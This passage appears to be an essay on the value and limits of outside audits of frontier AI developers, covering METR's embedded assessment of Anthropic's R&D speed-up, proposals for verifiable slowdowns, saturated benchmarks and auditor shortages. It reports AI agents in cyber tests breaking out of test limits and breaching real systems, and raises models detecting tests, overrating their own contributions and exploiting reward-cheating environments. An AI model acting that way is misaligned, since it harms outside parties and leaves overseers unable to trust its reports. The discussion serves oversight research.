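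Developers also have more to lose from an honest self-assessment as their products become more valuable. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that Anthropic was about to go public, possibly in the largest share offering ever. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

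METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. None of this shows that the share sale influenced Anthropic's wording, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, a reader of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

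More of the risk also arises before release, when customers and ordinary testers cannot see it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's last published figure was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained three such models between July and October.

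Some forecasters without that access had expected much less. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Developers increasingly use their own models both to build new models and to measure the results. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, that figure is too high, and running the same rating again would repeat the mistake. An outsider can have people grade a random sample, or compare the figure with a different kind of evidence. METR, for instance, looked at data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and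 guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

Outside checkers have this problem too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own models in its assessment, mostly to analyse data. A checker could reduce the dependence by repeating the important analyses with another developer's model.

### Amodei's case for a verifiable slowdown

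In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents will do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

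AI companies need evaluators because they compete. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to a rival that doesn't, so each wants to know that the others are keeping their word. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, and a company can easily break a promise to slow down without being noticed. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any such commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. He also concedes that publishing more doesn't solve the problem. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying of Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

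The formula above counts only the faults that a checker finds. But in an agreement between rivals, checks that find no faults are also valuable, because they give each company a reason to keep to the agreement.

The logic is sound, but measuring the pace may be harder than the essay suggests. If several companies promised not to improve their models at more than 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's estimate of 1.9 would put Anthropic over the limit. But the bottom of METR's interval is 1.5, and Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. A company accused of exceeding the limit could therefore cite a defensible analysis that put it within the limit.

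Limits on what goes into development would be easier to check, because computing power leaves records. But a limit on the growth of computing power might have missed this acceleration, since METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. A limit on automated research would get closer to the cause, though the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that auditors would have to tell which uses of AI inside a company count as automating AI research.

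In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic would gain if its rivals slowed down, so they have good reason to insist that the same evaluators, or equally strict ones, examine Anthropic. Some rivals may agree with the aim. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

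### Tests that run out at the top

The best evidence that checking is getting harder is that only 5 of the 228 tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. A model that could do 55% of all such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing all five (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). So even a perfect record on them doesn't show whether the model is reliable on long tasks or fails almost half of them. Replacement tasks are expensive, because measuring how long a two-week task takes a skilled person means paying somebody to work on it for two weeks.

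Systems are also becoming more complicated to test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation that affect the final result. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings that evaluators did not test.

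This is a strong objection to clearing a powerful model because of its test scores. A test that has become too easy for the model can still show that the model has reached a danger limit, but it cannot show that the model lacks some higher level of ability. A reassuring result is even weaker evidence if the model can recognize that it is being tested.

Much outside checking does not depend on such tests. An evaluator can check whether a monitor was switched on or whether safety tests came before the release, however capable the model is. METR reached a useful but uncertain view of Anthropic's pace even though it lacked tasks long enough for the newest models to fail. The index it used covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement.

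### Too few checkers

CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, whose help large companies now want. To assess Anthropic's pace, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, and held about fifteen interviews. Over eleven weeks, that staffing equals roughly half a year of one person's work on one question at one company.

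Anthropic has since given a larger METR team the access that Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Maurice Chiodo, who criticised embedding on other grounds, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited.

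Krell and Chiodo are right if the aim is to vouch for a whole company. A small team can check a specific claim much better, because it can examine a random sample. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training environments and 5% of them reward cheating. An evaluator who inspects 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad environment (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If only one of the 1,000 is bad, that chance is 6%. A team of six can therefore establish that a fault isn't common, but it can easily miss a rare one, and a single bad environment may be enough to cause harm. The evaluator also has to draw the sample from the full list, because a developer who picks the 60 can make sure they all look fine.

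The shortage is also a reason to begin early. Koivula and Tlaie recall that a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, and that a qualified inspector could have prevented it. More than twenty business owners then founded the association that became the first TÜV, Germany's system of independent safety inspection. Learning to inspect frontier AI also takes time, and a government that waits for a disaster will find few trained inspectors to hire. But rapid growth in auditing can lower its quality, so Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a body that audits them and can withdraw accreditation.

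### Whether the most useful checks are still feasible

Evaluators got much deeper access in 2026 than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six embedded staff publish, although it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators still need the company's approval to publish.

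The public has not gained as much. In METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That danger is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. It suggests that as models improve, more of the best evidence will have to stay private and readers will have to trust the evaluators more.

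A second evaluator with the same access as the first could partly replace public evidence. Some audits are not yet possible, and the Institute for Progress recommends that government and industry develop new verification technology for them, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

### When a weak check does harm

A weak check can be worse than no check if people trust a clean result too much. In the example of Larkspur's successor, the chance of a serious missed fault was 5%. If the checker would find such a fault 40% of the time, a clean report should lower a reader's estimate to about 3.1%. If the checker would find it only 6% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 4.7%. Few customers will do this calculation, and most will read both reports as "passed".

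Suppose a hospital responds to a clean report by letting the successor work without supervision, which adds $100 million to the loss if the agent is faulty. Even with the better checker, there is a 3% chance that the agent is faulty and the report is clean (0.05 × 0.6). The extra expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the $2.2 million the check was worth. The hospital would have been better off without the report, or if it had interpreted the report correctly.

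Krell describes partial security audits in which two auditors find real faults in the areas they reach, and calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His complaint is about how people use such audits, because the faults were still worth finding. If nobody outside checks a system, customers rely on the developer's own assessment rather than becoming more cautious, and that can give false assurance too. The better remedy is for the checker to put the main limits next to the conclusion, in words a customer's purchasing manager will understand, and to name the uses the result does not support.

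### Damage done by the tests themselves

Outside testing can also harm uninvolved people. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases in which models went beyond the limits of cyber tests run by outside evaluators. Evaluators at UK AISI had deliberately switched off a safeguard and allowed internet access to learn what the models could do under realistic conditions. Agents then took unauthorised actions involving real services outside the simulated networks. UK AISI counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another developer. Its monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

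The other case was at Irregular, the security company. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) that Anthropic had already disclosed, at the end of July, that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

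Developers' own tests carry the same risk. The attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an internal OpenAI test, was far larger than either case in OpenAI's disclosure, so these incidents are not a good argument for leaving testing to developers. They do show that the expected cost of a check rises with capability, because evaluators test versions with fewer safeguards, and those versions become more dangerous with each generation. For example, if a test has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of damage (invented figures), its expected cost is $200,000 more than the evaluator's fee.

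This also makes it harder to fix the shortage of checkers by adding more, because every new evaluator that runs such tests is another place where something can escape. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations and how it agrees with evaluators on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. A company that commissions a cyber test should settle the same points in writing, and ask who will watch the test overnight and at weekends and who will pay if the agent damages somebody else's system.

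### Ordinary systems in wide use

A less capable system can also do serious harm if enough people depend on it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warns that automated systems used in areas such as employment and housing can learn from biased or unrepresentative data and draw conclusions that are hard to explain. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. That could happen if checkers concentrated on the most capable models.

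The formula supports this concern. Suppose a simple hiring tool screens two million applicants a year and, if faulty, wrongly rejects 1% of them at an average loss of $2,000 each, for a total loss of $40 million. If the chance of a fault is 20%, the chance of finding it is 70% and the chance that employers act on the finding is 70%, a $100,000 check is worth about $3.8 million after subtracting its cost. That is more than the check of Larkspur's advanced agent is worth in its better case. The figures are invented, but the comparison is plausible because auditors can count the applicants a hiring tool rejects, and the tool is unlikely to detect a test.

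A poor law can waste much of that value. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that a 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the law is apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do. If employers acted on only 10% of findings, the same check would be worth about $460,000. The check's value also depends on the workplace. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that even well-run model evaluations cannot prevent harm on their own, because harm depends on the organisation and setting in which people use the system. For example, a biased score does less damage if a recruiter reads every rejected application.

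Audits of hiring tools and checks on frontier models compete less for staff than for money and political attention. A hiring audit needs statisticians and employment lawyers, few of whom would otherwise look for scheming in a frontier model. But a legislature can easily pass one law on AI audits and then do nothing more. If that law applies only above a computing threshold, as the one in Illinois does, it doesn't cover the hiring tool.
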